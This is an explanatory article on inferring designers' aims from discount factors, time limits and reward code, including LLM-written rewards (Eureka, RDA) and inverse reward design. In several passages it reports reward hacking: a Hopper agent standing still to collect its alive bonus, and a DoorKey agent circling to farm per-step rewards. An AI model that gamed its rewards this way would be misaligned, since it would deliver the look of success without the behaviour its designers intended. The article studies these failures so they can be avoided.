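"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares agents that can observe the remaining time with agents that cannot. The experiments covered 19 standard control tasks and used PPO, a common learning method, with ten random seeds. Observing the time improved performance and stability on several tasks. With γ = 0.99, agents without this information often kept up at first and then levelled off, because they reached the time limit more often as they learned to fall less. With γ = 1, their training often collapsed. On Hopper, one robot stood still and collected its bonus for staying alive, which an observer could easily mistake for what the designers wanted.

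On a pole-balancing task, the time-aware critic learned to predict smaller returns as the deadline approached, while the critic without a clock learned a single constant value. Anyone who inspected the time-aware critic's predictions could therefore work out the time limit.

### Timeouts and true endings

If the deadline exists only for convenience in training, the agent shouldn't be told about it, because a robot meant to walk indefinitely shouldn't learn to dive at step 300. In such tasks, Pardo and colleagues treat a timeout the way Pronovost and colleagues treat an emergency stop. The learner keeps γV(s′) in its target, because more reward would have followed, and drops it only when a fall or a completed task ends the episode.

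Suppose an agent in the corridor moves from cell 2 to cell 3 on its eighth step, with the bare success signal and γ = 0.9. Cell 3 is one step from the goal, so it is worth 1 and the move is worth 0.9. If the learner treats the timeout at that step as a true ending, it records the move as worth 0, the same as a failure.

A small grid world shows how much this choice matters. One corner pays 50 and the opposite corner pays 20, each move costs 1, and episodes stop after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents with the same rewards and the same limit:

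| Agent | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Knows the time left | Go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| No clock, timeouts treated as true endings | Head for the nearest goal even if there is no time to reach it |
| No clock, value estimates continue past timeouts | Head for the goal that pays 50 |

The first agent solves a three-step task, and the third solves a task with no deadline. An observer therefore needs to know both how long the episodes are and how the learner handles timeouts to work out which task the designer had in mind.

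In the robot tests, Hopper agents trained with estimates that continued past timeouts learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even though their training episodes lasted only 200 steps. In the cube-pushing task, agents trained this way reached far more targets in evaluations of 1,000 steps. The change also helped learners that reuse stored experience. In a grid world with a limit of 200 steps, a large store badly slowed learning when timeouts counted as true endings. When the estimates continued past timeouts, learning was much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

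Code that treats reaching a time limit the same as finishing the task is weak evidence that its designer thinks the task ends at the limit, because Pardo and colleagues describe treating them alike as a common mistake. Code gives better evidence of the designer's beliefs when it separates the two, since someone had to decide which endings were part of the task.

### The discount factor as a horizon

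A discount factor implies a rough horizon, without the sharp cut-off of a time limit. A reward of 1 on every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 gives the same total as ten undiscounted steps. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, suggests calculating how far in the future a reward must be to keep only 10% of its value. The table uses the slides' example of a self-driving car that acts every tenth of a second.

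| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | That many steps in seconds | Delay at which a reward keeps 10% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 s | 2.19 s |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10 s | 22.9 s |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 100 s | 230 s |

The same γ would correspond to a different number of seconds for a car that acts once a second, so an observer needs to know the length of a time step to interpret it. If a team changes the time step but leaves γ at 0.99, it probably didn't choose γ with a particular number of seconds in mind.

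We can also read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Suppose the agent doesn't discount rewards, but the episode can end in this way. The agent receives a reward n steps away only if the episode continues n times, which has probability γⁿ. The reward's expected value is therefore γⁿ times its size, the same as under discounting. The average episode lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps.

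An agent that doesn't care about delay but may be interrupted behaves like one that discounts. An agent that can't tell how many steps have passed is a rough example. If it spends its episodes bumping into the wall under an eight-step limit, each step appears to have a 1/8 chance of ending the episode, which has the same effect as γ = 7/8 = 0.875. If the designer also sets γ = 0.9, the two factors multiply, and the agent plans as if γ were about 0.79. Someone who inferred γ from the agent's behaviour would underestimate the designer's patience.

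### Working out γ from a choice

When an observer knows the rewards, a single choice can narrow down γ. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.5 one step away or a reward of 1 eight steps away, but not both. It is indifferent when

0.5γ = γ⁸, so γ⁷ = 0.5 and γ ≈ 0.906

If a fully trained agent chooses the larger reward, its γ is above 0.906. If it chooses the smaller one, either its γ is below 0.906 or something else, such as a limit of seven steps, rules out the longer trip.

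How much the observer learns from this depends on which values of γ she thought likely. If she considered 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 equally likely, the patient choice rules out only 0.9 and gives her 0.415 bits, while the impatient choice would leave only 0.9 and give her 2 bits. To distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 with the same two rewards, she would need to place the larger reward between 69 and 693 steps beyond the smaller. In the five-cell corridor, a fully trained agent with the bare success signal walks straight to the goal at any γ above 0 and below 1, so she can learn almost nothing about γ from its route.

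An observer can learn more about γ from an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose the agent sometimes steps back, and the log of its odds of stepping forward is proportional to how much better the forward step is. Under the bare success signal, that advantage is 1 − γ² in cell 3 and γ(1 − γ²) in cell 2, so dividing the second log-odds by the first gives γ. If the agent steps forward 87.0% of the time in cell 3 and 84.7% of the time in cell 2, its log-odds are about 1.90 and 1.71, so γ is 0.9. But the observer would need well over a thousand visits to each cell just to be confident that the two percentages differ.

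### When choices cannot settle γ

All of these calculations require knowing the rewards. An observer who sees only behaviour has to infer the rewards and γ together, a problem economists have studied for decades in people's choices about work, schooling and retirement.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, considered a person who repeatedly picks from a few options, with preferences that partly vary at random. They proved that for any discount factor, any distribution for the random part and any preferences for one reference option, exactly one set of preferences for the other options fits the observed choices perfectly. Choices alone therefore can't rule out any discount factor, including 0, which would mean the person doesn't care about the future at all.

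A designer can build foresight into either the discount factor or the rewards and get the same behaviour. In the corridor, suppose one designer rewards only success and sets γ = 0.9, while another sets γ = 0 and gives a reward of 0.1 for every forward step. Both agents walk straight to the goal. If the second designer instead rewarded each move with its full value under the first designer's set-up, the two agents would make the same mistakes equally often, even if their mistakes depended on those values.

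To identify the discount factor, an observer has to assume something about the rewards. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compare situations that offer the same immediate reward but lead to different futures. In one of their examples, from research on American drug insurance, patients paid 25% of the cost of their prescriptions while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there to $5,726. A patient with no foresight would cut back only after passing $2,510, but one who looked ahead would start to cut back before reaching it late in the year, while still paying only 25%.

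A comparison like this generally narrows the discount factor to a finite number of values, leaving aside those very close to 1, but it may not identify a single value as many researchers had assumed. Abbring and Daljord show this, and in one of their numerical examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices, even though they correspond to horizons of about 1.5 and 20 periods. A person's response to a change in the future can be small because they care little about the future, even when the change is large, or because the change itself is small, even when they care a great deal.

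When one option is to stop for good, the equation for the discount factor has only one solution. Once the person stops, later events no longer depend on the earlier situation, which makes the equation linear.

Another approach, taken by Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), is to assume a formula for the rewards with only a few unknown numbers in it. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports that this generally identifies the discount factor and the unknown numbers together, but the answer depends on the formula. Abbring and Daljord complain that such formulas often have no economic justification, and that many other researchers fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95.

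A human overseer may not have a single discount factor, because people often discount the wait from now to the next period more steeply than later waits. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this pattern with two parameters and uses two comparisons to narrow down their values.

In machine learning, the same problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer who sees behaviour under two different, known discount factors can recover the shared reward up to a constant. Their result covers experts who add a measured amount of randomness to their choices.

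Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) dropped that last requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They gave a program the full policies of several experts who shared a reward but had different values of γ, and searched all combinations of γ in steps of 0.01. Each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns. In each of their three small test tasks, only the true combination was consistent with the policies of three experts. With two experts in the simplest task, every combination was consistent with some reward, and about 40% of those rewards transferred badly to new tasks.

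Their practical methods were less exact. In one task, a method estimated the experts' discount factors at about 0, 0.35 and 1, which ranked the experts correctly by patience but didn't match the true values. An observer of a single published agent has less evidence, since she sees only one policy trained with one γ.

Someone who reads the training data has much more information than the economists, because she sees the rewards as well as the choices. If the rewards include potential-based shaping with moves in both directions, she can calculate γ from the rewards alone.

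### Whether γ belongs to the task or to the learner

An observer who knows that γ is 0.99 still has to decide whether the designer cares less about later rewards or chose that value only to make training work.

Sometimes γ clearly expresses an aim. Yao and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator more aggressively than others because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. They also describe a health app whose users choose between goals for the next year, for one to two years, and for longer. If a designer set γ to match a user's choice, its value would be good evidence of what that user wanted.

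Most values of γ in reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. Knox separates two discount factors that papers often treat as one. One belongs to the problem and determines how to score a finished policy. The other belongs to the learning algorithm and is usually lower, because a lower value makes training more stable, although the objective then matches the problem less closely. In the deep reinforcement learning papers that Knox had seen, the algorithm's γ was never above 0.999 and usually no higher than 0.99. For a car that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 reduces a crash one minute away to about 0.2% of its weight, which is probably far less than any designer thinks it should count.

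Training with a shorter horizon than the one that matters saves computing time, and *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, shows that it can also produce better policies. If an agent plans with an exact model of its environment, shortening the horizon cannot improve the plan. But if it has estimated the model from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon can beat planning with the true one. The paper uses learning theory to explain this. A longer horizon lets the planner choose from a larger set of policies, and when data is limited, the planner is more likely to pick one that exploits errors in the model.

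Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalence for a common way of learning values. A *regulariser* is a term that keeps a learner from fitting accidents in its data. Let γₑ be the discount factor that the designer uses to judge the result, and γ the lower one used in training. Training with γ gives the same sequence of estimates as training with γₑ and adding the penalty

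λV(s)², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

if the designer also multiplies the rewards by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. The lower discount factor therefore does the same job as a mild penalty on large value estimates, and nobody would take such a penalty for a statement about patience.

The experiments fit this account. Across 1,000 randomly generated 4 × 4 grid worlds judged at γₑ = 0.99, lower values of γ gave much more accurate estimates when data were scarce. The researchers then trained simulated robots for 200,000 steps or fewer and judged them by total undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, but lower values generally did better with fewer steps, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot called Ant. Results varied a lot between robots, so Amit and colleagues advise designers to try several values for each environment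 and amount of data.

The aim in these robot experiments never changed and involved no discounting. Taken literally, γ = 0.8 would mean that the designers cared about roughly the next five steps of Ant's walk, and γ = 0.99 that they cared about the next hundred. The difference actually reflects how much data the learner had. On this reading, γ still contains excess information, but about the designer's resources and tuning results rather than her goals.

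The way a team scores its finished agents is often a better guide to what it wants. If it trains with γ = 0.99 but reports plain sums of reward over 1,000 steps, as Pardo and colleagues do for their standard control tasks, the discount factor is probably a setting of the learning algorithm rather than part of the goal. At the start of a training episode, a reward on the last step has a weight of only 0.00004, but the reported score counts it in full. Raising γ as learning progresses, as in the large training projects that Amit and colleagues cite, also suggests that γ is a learning setting, because the change would make little sense if the starting value described what the designers wanted.

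Knox recommends no discounting when defining any episodic task, partly because people don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting and partly because undiscounted totals are easier to read. If a designer usually follows this advice, a γ below 1 in her task definition is more informative, since she must have had a reason to depart from it. In tasks that never end, a γ below 1 keeps the return finite, so an observer should expect to see it whatever the designer thinks about delay.

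### Token limits and cut-off answers

The distinction between a designer's aims and the needs of training is especially clear with language models. If a model receives its reward only when a program checks the final answer, γ = 0.99 would reduce the credit for a token 1,000 steps before the end to about 0.00004 of that reward, and γ = 0.999 would do the same to a token 10,000 steps before the end. A designer who wants the opening of a long solution to receive credit has to set γ at or very near 1. Such a value shows that she expects long answers, but she may still object to the computation they use, which she can limit with a length penalty.

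She also needs a limit on the number of tokens, since otherwise an answer could go on indefinitely. An observer can find this limit, like the corridor's, by looking for answers that stop at the same length, often mid-sentence. It is harder to tell whether the limit reflects the designer's estimate of how much working a hard problem needs or only what her computers could store. If the limit is far above the length of nearly all correct answers, the first explanation is less likely.

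Cut-off answers raise the same question as timeouts. If the grading program checks for a final answer in a box, a solution that runs out of tokens first scores 0, the same as a wrong one. In an invented example, a careful method is right 80% of the time when it finishes, but runs over the limit in 40% of attempts. A quick method always finishes and is right half the time. With cut-off answers scored 0, the careful method averages 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the quick one averages 0.5, so training favours the quick method. Someone who studied the trained model might conclude that its designers preferred short reasoning, even though they had written no length penalty.

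The designer could instead leave cut-off answers out of the training update. The careful method would then score 0.8 and win, but training would not encourage the model to finish within the limit. Scoring a cut-off answer as wrong makes sense if users will face the same limit, and leaving it out makes sense if the limit exists only to save computing during training. As with robots, though, a designer may score cut-off answers as wrong without having considered the difference.

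## Reward code written by language models

In the examples so far, a person chose the reward terms and their weights. In some newer systems, a language model writes the reward code, and the person supplies a task description, a simulator and a way to score the trained agent. An observer who finds a penalty in that code can't assume the person cared about it, because the model might have written it for anyone.

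### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. Their system works in rounds:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, leaving out any existing reward code. The prompt combines this extract with a description of the task and general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Each program returns the total reward and the value of every term in it.
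3. The system trains an agent with each program that runs, and scores the agent with a human-written success measure.
4. The system keeps the program with the best score and compiles a report on its training, listing the success measure and the value of each term at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning program and the report, and writes 16 revised programs for the next round.

After five rounds, the system returns the best program it has found. The researchers ran this search five times for each task, so the system could test up to 400 programs per task.

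One task was to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. In one round, the report showed that the upright-posture term had stayed near 3.3 throughout training, while the speed term had risen from about 1 to over 200. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energetic actions, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. In a test on nine tasks, reporting only the success measure, without the separate terms, lowered the average score by 28.6%.

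### Comparison with human rewards

The paper compares Eureka with human-written rewards on 29 tasks, nine from the robot simulator Isaac Gym and 20 involving a pair of robot hands. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the other 20. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the paper's claim that Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of tasks seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52%, with each task's score capped so that a few huge gains would not dominate it.

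The comparison between Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones was biased in both directions. The learning algorithm used settings that worked well with the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its programs using the same success measure that the researchers later used for the comparison. Its first programs did worse than the human rewards on average, and it overtook them only after several rounds of training and revision.

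To see whether Eureka had merely rewritten familiar rewards, the researchers calculated its reward and the human reward for each step its agents took while training on the Isaac tasks, then correlated the two. Most correlations were weak, a few were negative, and they tended to be lower on harder tasks. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet drawer had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward, yet it improved on the success-only reward about 12 times as much as the human reward did.

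Two rewards can be weakly correlated and still have the same best policy. On a straight walk through the corridor, the bare success signal gives 0, 0, 0, 1, and the engineered reward with a bonus on the third step gives 1, 1, 3, 2. Their correlation is only 0.17, but both have the same best policy when each backward step cancels the matching forward bonus.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a related system that takes more human input in *Text2Reward*. An expert describes the environment in a compact outline of Python classes, and the prompt can include an existing reward for a similar task. GPT-4 writes the reward code and corrects it if the code produces errors. On 13 of 17 robot-manipulation tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as, or better than, agents trained with expert-written rewards.

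The user can also watch a video of the agent and ask for changes in plain words. When a four-legged robot learned to lie down the wrong way up, the user wrote that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward corrected this. The original instruction had not specified which way up the robot should be, so this part of the reward reflects a requirement the user added after seeing the result.

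### Whose knowledge is in the code

The language model learns general habits of reward design from its training data. The humanoid's energy penalty is probably one of these, since energy appears in neither the task description nor the success measure. Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen much about their tasks, because both benchmarks came out around or after its training cut-off in September 2021. But they also note that researchers had already widely used other forms of many Isaac tasks, so GPT-4 could have learned common ways of rewarding a running humanoid without having seen this version.

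The generated reward code also reflects the beliefs of the people who wrote the prompt. Eureka's general advice is to keep reward terms within a fixed range and rescale any term that is much larger than the others. The task descriptions, which mostly came from the benchmarks, can be more specific. According to one, a robot hand passing an object to another hand has to throw it, because the hand holding the object can't reach the target. If the generated reward includes a bonus for throwing, the bonus reflects something that the benchmark's designers knew.

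Names and calculations in the environment's source code can also contain knowledge about what to reward. The extract for the humanoid includes a variable called `potentials`, equal to minus the distance to a target divided by the length of a time step. Its increase from one step to the next is the robot's speed towards the target, so the prompt still contained a human estimate of progress after the script had removed the reward code. In a version of the humanoid task with human feedback, GPT-4's first program had inputs called `energy_cost_scale`, `joints_at_limit_cost_scale` and `death_cost`, whose names already specified what the reward should discourage, and it used all three as penalties.

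The success measure is the fourth source, and it can conflict with the task description. In the task DoorOpenInward, the described goal is to close an open door, but an attempt counts as a success when the door-handle distance exceeds 0.5, which presumably means the door is open. Eureka keeps whichever program scores best on the measure, so over several rounds its code should come to reflect the measure more than the description.

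### How much selection can pass on

If the prompt doesn't include the success measure, selection conveys only limited information about it. Choosing the best of 16 programs has 16 possible outcomes, so it conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and five rounds convey at most 20 bits.

The exact limit is slightly higher because Eureka can return the winner of an earlier round. There are 16 + 16² + 16³ + 16⁴ + 16⁵ = 1,118,480 possible results, or 20.1 bits. Choosing the best of five searches adds log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, for a total of 22.4. Probably less than this is about the designer, because much of the information may be about the simulated physics or chance differences between training runs. The limit also covers only what selection adds, and the task description may already contain a lot about the designer.

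Written feedback can convey much more information. Eureka's reports give about ten values for each term, usually to two decimal places. If a term ranges from 0 to 1, each value has 101 possibilities, so ten values can contain at most 66.6 bits (10 × log₂ 101). The actual amount is lower because successive values tend to be similar, and most of the information describes how training went rather than what the person wanted.

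In the human-feedback version of Eureka, GPT-4 wrote only one reward program per round, so there were no alternatives to select among and all the new information about the person's preferences came from comments. The first humanoid moved in squat jumps, the second walked like a duck with its torso very low, and the third hopped on one foot. The person described each fault in ordinary language, and GPT-4 added terms for alternating legs, torso height and equal use of both legs. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred the resulting agent to the original Eureka agent, although it ran a little more slowly. The success measure counted only forward progress, so selecting programs by it for 400 rounds would not have revealed this preference for a natural gait.

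### Reading a generated reward line by line

Ma and colleagues publish a reward function for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. The table shows a simplified version of the revised function.

| Line | What it computes | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| `rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2` | 0 at the target orientation, rising to at most 1 | Turning the object is the main task |
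| `rotation_reward = exp(-30 * rot_diff)` | 1 at the target, falling to a half about 35° away | The object must get fairly close to the target to earn much |
| `min_distance = min(norm(fingertip_pos - object_pos))` | The distance from the object to the nearest fingertip | The hand should keep hold of the object |
| `distance_reward = exp(-10 * min_distance)` | 1 at zero distance, halving every 0.07 m | Even a small gap matters |
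| `angular_velocity_penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0` | 0 up to a speed of 0.5, almost 1 just above it, then falling | The object should not spin fast, judging by the name |
| `total_reward = 0.5 * rotation_reward + 0.3 * distance_reward - 0.2 * angular_velocity_penalty` | The weighted sum | Orientation matters most |

The penalty does almost the opposite of what its name suggests. It is largest just above the threshold, at nearly 0.2, and shrinks as the object spins faster, to 0.016 at a speed of 1 and about 0.0001 at a speed of 2. Someone who read only the name and the threshold would misunderstand what this reward encourages.

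An observer who sees only the numbers would make a different mistake. She would conclude that the designer objects to speeds just above 0.5 and hardly minds faster ones. Suppose she varies the speed and holds the other inputs fixed. The reward is lower by 0.121 at a speed of 0.6 and by 0.016 at a speed of 1. She can recover the 5 in the formula as 2/0.4, because the ratio of the unrounded figures is e² and the speeds differ by 0.4. She can also find the threshold by looking for the sudden drop.

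The code and its output together show that the formula is probably a mistake. GPT-4 explained a similar term in another program as a penalty for large angular velocities, which supports this. That program scored 10.43, compared with 9.29 for the one before it, so its score gave no reason to reject the faulty penalty.

Testing the output can also expose errors that the names hide. The program stores each orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers that still represents the same orientation if all four signs are reversed. But the first line in the table gives 0 for one version of the target orientation and 1 for the other, so the rotation reward drops from 1 to almost 0. This would affect training only if the simulator produced both versions.

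Other details are visible only in the code because they never affect the rewards. In one program, GPT-4 wrote the number 20 directly into the formula for the rotation reward, then set a variable called `rotation_temp` to 20 and never used it. Eureka's prompt requires a named "temperature" for every transformed reward term, so the unused variable reflects that formatting rule rather than a belief about the task.

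### Feedback from video

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, added video to this process. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks and write a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 reviews images of what the agent did, scores each subtask and describes what went wrong to guide the next revision. Over five rounds, selecting among four candidates per round for tabletop tasks provides at most 10 bits of information, and selecting among eight for humanoid tasks provides at most 15, but the comments are not bound by these limits.

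The researchers compared four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks. They measured how often the agents succeeded and used GPT-4.1 to rate how well the agents followed the instructions in videos. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Success | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hand-written, with feedback along the way | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
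| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The success-only result shows how much the extra reward terms helped agents learn in the available training time. The comparison between human-written and generated rewards is less fair, because RDA and Eureka could revise their rewards over five rounds while the human-written rewards stayed fixed.

On four longer humanoid tasks, RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's, but it scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with Eureka's 0.47. The human-designed rewards scored 0.08 for success and 0.25 for following instructions. These ratings favour RDA somewhat, because it revises its rewards using one model's judgement of images, and the researchers evaluated the results with another model from the same company. A panel of people would be a more independent check.

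In one humanoid task, the instruction was to walk towards a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. RDA's list of subtasks included placing both hands on the back of the box. An early agent got the box to the goal by leaning on it with its torso. RDA treated this as a failure and changed the reward so that the weaker hand's contact limited the credit for pushing the box forward. A reader of the revised code might conclude that the designer insisted on using both hands, although there was nothing about hands in the instruction.

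In tests on two tasks, the video analysis made the largest difference. Adding it raised the average score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83. The success rate also rose with the number of candidates per round, from 0.20 with one to 0.51 with two and 1.0 with eight.

### When generated rewards fail

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5 on grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one condition the model had a single attempt, and in another it could revise its reward up to three times after short training runs. The table gives average success rates from ten runs for four of their tasks.

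| Task | Sparse reward only | One attempt | With revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, adding a generated reward lowered the success rate. In a common failure that the researchers call *reward flooding*, small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for success. In DoorKey, one program gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, like the bicycle rider that circled to collect progress bonuses, and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

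Other programs used the wrong numbers for actions or tried to read information that didn't exist. When the prompt described the interface in full, the researchers' checks found no such errors. These mistakes are therefore evidence of gaps in the prompt, not of beliefs about the task.

The researchers also tested what caused the improvement from revision. The standard feedback included training results, a general list of common reward-design failures and specific warnings about the current program. With only the training results, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the general list, but not the specific warnings, raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from advice people had put in the prompt.

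In a stricter comparison, the researchers gave the single-attempt condition the same interface description and general advice as the revision condition. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same two tasks. None of the six differences between the conditions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Revision may still help, but these tests don't reliably separate its effect from that of a better prompt.

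Success also depended far more on which program the model generated than on chance in training. On DoorKey, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across rewards the model wrote from the same prompt, but only 0.3 points across repeated training runs. In a further experiment, the reward program accounted for 96% of the variation, though the interval was wide (66% to 100%). Since one prompt can produce such different programs, a single program is weak evidence about the person who wrote the prompt.

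### The model's habits and the designer's beliefs

One view is that machine-written rewards reveal less about the individual designer because they follow common engineering habits. In an invented example, an observer thinks a designer is equally likely to care about saving energy or not. Among people who write their own rewards, 60% of those who care add an energy penalty, compared with 10% of those who don't. A language model adds one 90% of the time for designers who care and 70% of the time for those who don't. Checking for the penalty gives the observer an average of 0.21 bits of information about the designer's view when a person wrote the reward, but only 0.05 bits when the model did.

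Some generated programs support this view. A reward that RDA wrote for plugging in a charger uses a distance scale of 0.25 m for approaching the charger, and according to a comment in the code, the scales come from "typical tabletop manipulation ranges". Without the comment, an observer might take 0.25 m for someone's estimate for this particular task. The same program gives its largest weight, 8, to success, but RDA prompts for a large success reward in every task.

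The opposing view is that generated rewards contain more knowledge about the task than the designer had. Eureka's results partly support this. In a task where two robot hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, the human-written reward led to a success rate of 0.11. Starting from that reward, Eureka produced one that led to a rate of 0.91. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter, such as the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket, but are less good at turning them into a reward.

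Eureka's early rewards were usually worse than the human ones, and it improved them by training many agents. Much of what the final code contains about the task may have come from those training runs, so better results don't show that the language model knew more than the designer from the start. The faulty speed penalty also shows that a program can score well while one of its terms does nearly the opposite of what was intended.

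A reward program written by a language model can contain a lot of information about the task and very little about the designer who requested it. An observer who wants to learn about the designer could run the same model several times with a neutral description of the task. If most of the resulting programs include an energy penalty, as the designer's does, the penalty is weak evidence about the designer. If the penalty appears only with the designer's own description, she has better evidence that the designer cared about energy.

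## Inferring a designer from the reward

To judge an energy penalty in machine-written code, an observer had to ask what the same language model would have written for somebody else. When the designer is a person, the observer can similarly ask which rewards that person could have written and how well each would have served their aims. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this question into a method in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind when writing it.

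In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward covers nothing else. If the robot then comes to lava and takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through. But Alice never considered lava, so its absence from her reward isn't evidence that she is indifferent to the robot crossing it.

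### A model of the designer

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on a route and the number of lava cells it crosses. If w* stands for the weights that express what the designer really wants, the probability that she writes the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
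| M̃ | The training environment, without any reward |
| ξ | A route the agent might take |
| φ(ξ) | The features of that route |
| π | The designer's forecast of which routes the agent will take in M̃ if she gives it the reward w̃ |
| E[w*·φ(ξ)] | The average worth of those routes by her true weights |
| β | How reliably she picks a good reward: 0 means at random, and a large value means nearly always the best one |
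| ∝ | Divide by the total over all the rewards she could have written, so that the probabilities add up to 1 |

A designer is likely to write a reward if it would produce behaviour she likes in the training environment. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer her aim from the reward she wrote.

Suppose an observer thinks Alice is equally likely to mind lava or not. Alice gains 1 when the agent reaches the target and loses 0.1 for each step it takes. If she minds lava, she loses another 1 when the agent crosses it. The training map has a four-step route across lava and a six-step route around it. Alice can write a reward with a lava penalty, which makes the agent go around, or one without, which makes it cross.

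| Alice's aim | Worth of crossing | Worth of going round | Chance that she leaves out the penalty (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind lava | 0.6 | 0.4 | 73.1% |
| She minds lava | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8% |

The first percentage is e³/(e³ + e²), because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.4 = 2. If Alice leaves out the penalty, the observer's probability that she doesn't mind lava rises from 50% to 97.6%, a gain of 0.84 bits. If the observer thinks Alice is careless and sets β to 1, the probability rises only to 64%.

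Without lava on the training map, both rewards produce the same behaviour, so Alice is equally likely to write either one whatever her aim. Seeing which one she wrote leaves the observer's probability at 50%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inferring a designer's intentions from a reward to how people understand each other. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. A missing penalty is informative in the same way, but only if including it would have made a difference.

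This also limits what the method can recover. In the corridor, a perfect planner behaves the same wherever the bonus of 3 lies, so the observer can't tell which step the designer thinks is hardest. To infer that, the observer would need a model in which the designer expects the learner to struggle and puts the largest bonus where she thinks it needs the most help. Inverse reward design infers what a designer wants, so it misses much of the excess information in a shaping term, which is about how she thinks the task works.

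### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared a robot that took the written reward literally with one that used it to infer what the designer might have wanted, counting the runs in which each robot entered lava.

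The inferring robot samples possible reward weights and plans for the worst of them. In training, any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour, so the sample includes some large lava penalties and the robot keeps away from lava.

In the simplest test, the robot could recognise all four types of terrain, including the target. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could mistake a lava cell for its goal, while the inferring robot tended to choose a target on which both sensors agreed.

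A harder version gave the robot only 50 raw numbers per cell and no lava detector. The designer's intended weights were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, the inferring robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple tests. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three terrains. When a map had several lava cells, the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one of them as the target.

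The inferring robot avoided everything unfamiliar, good or bad. The researchers note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

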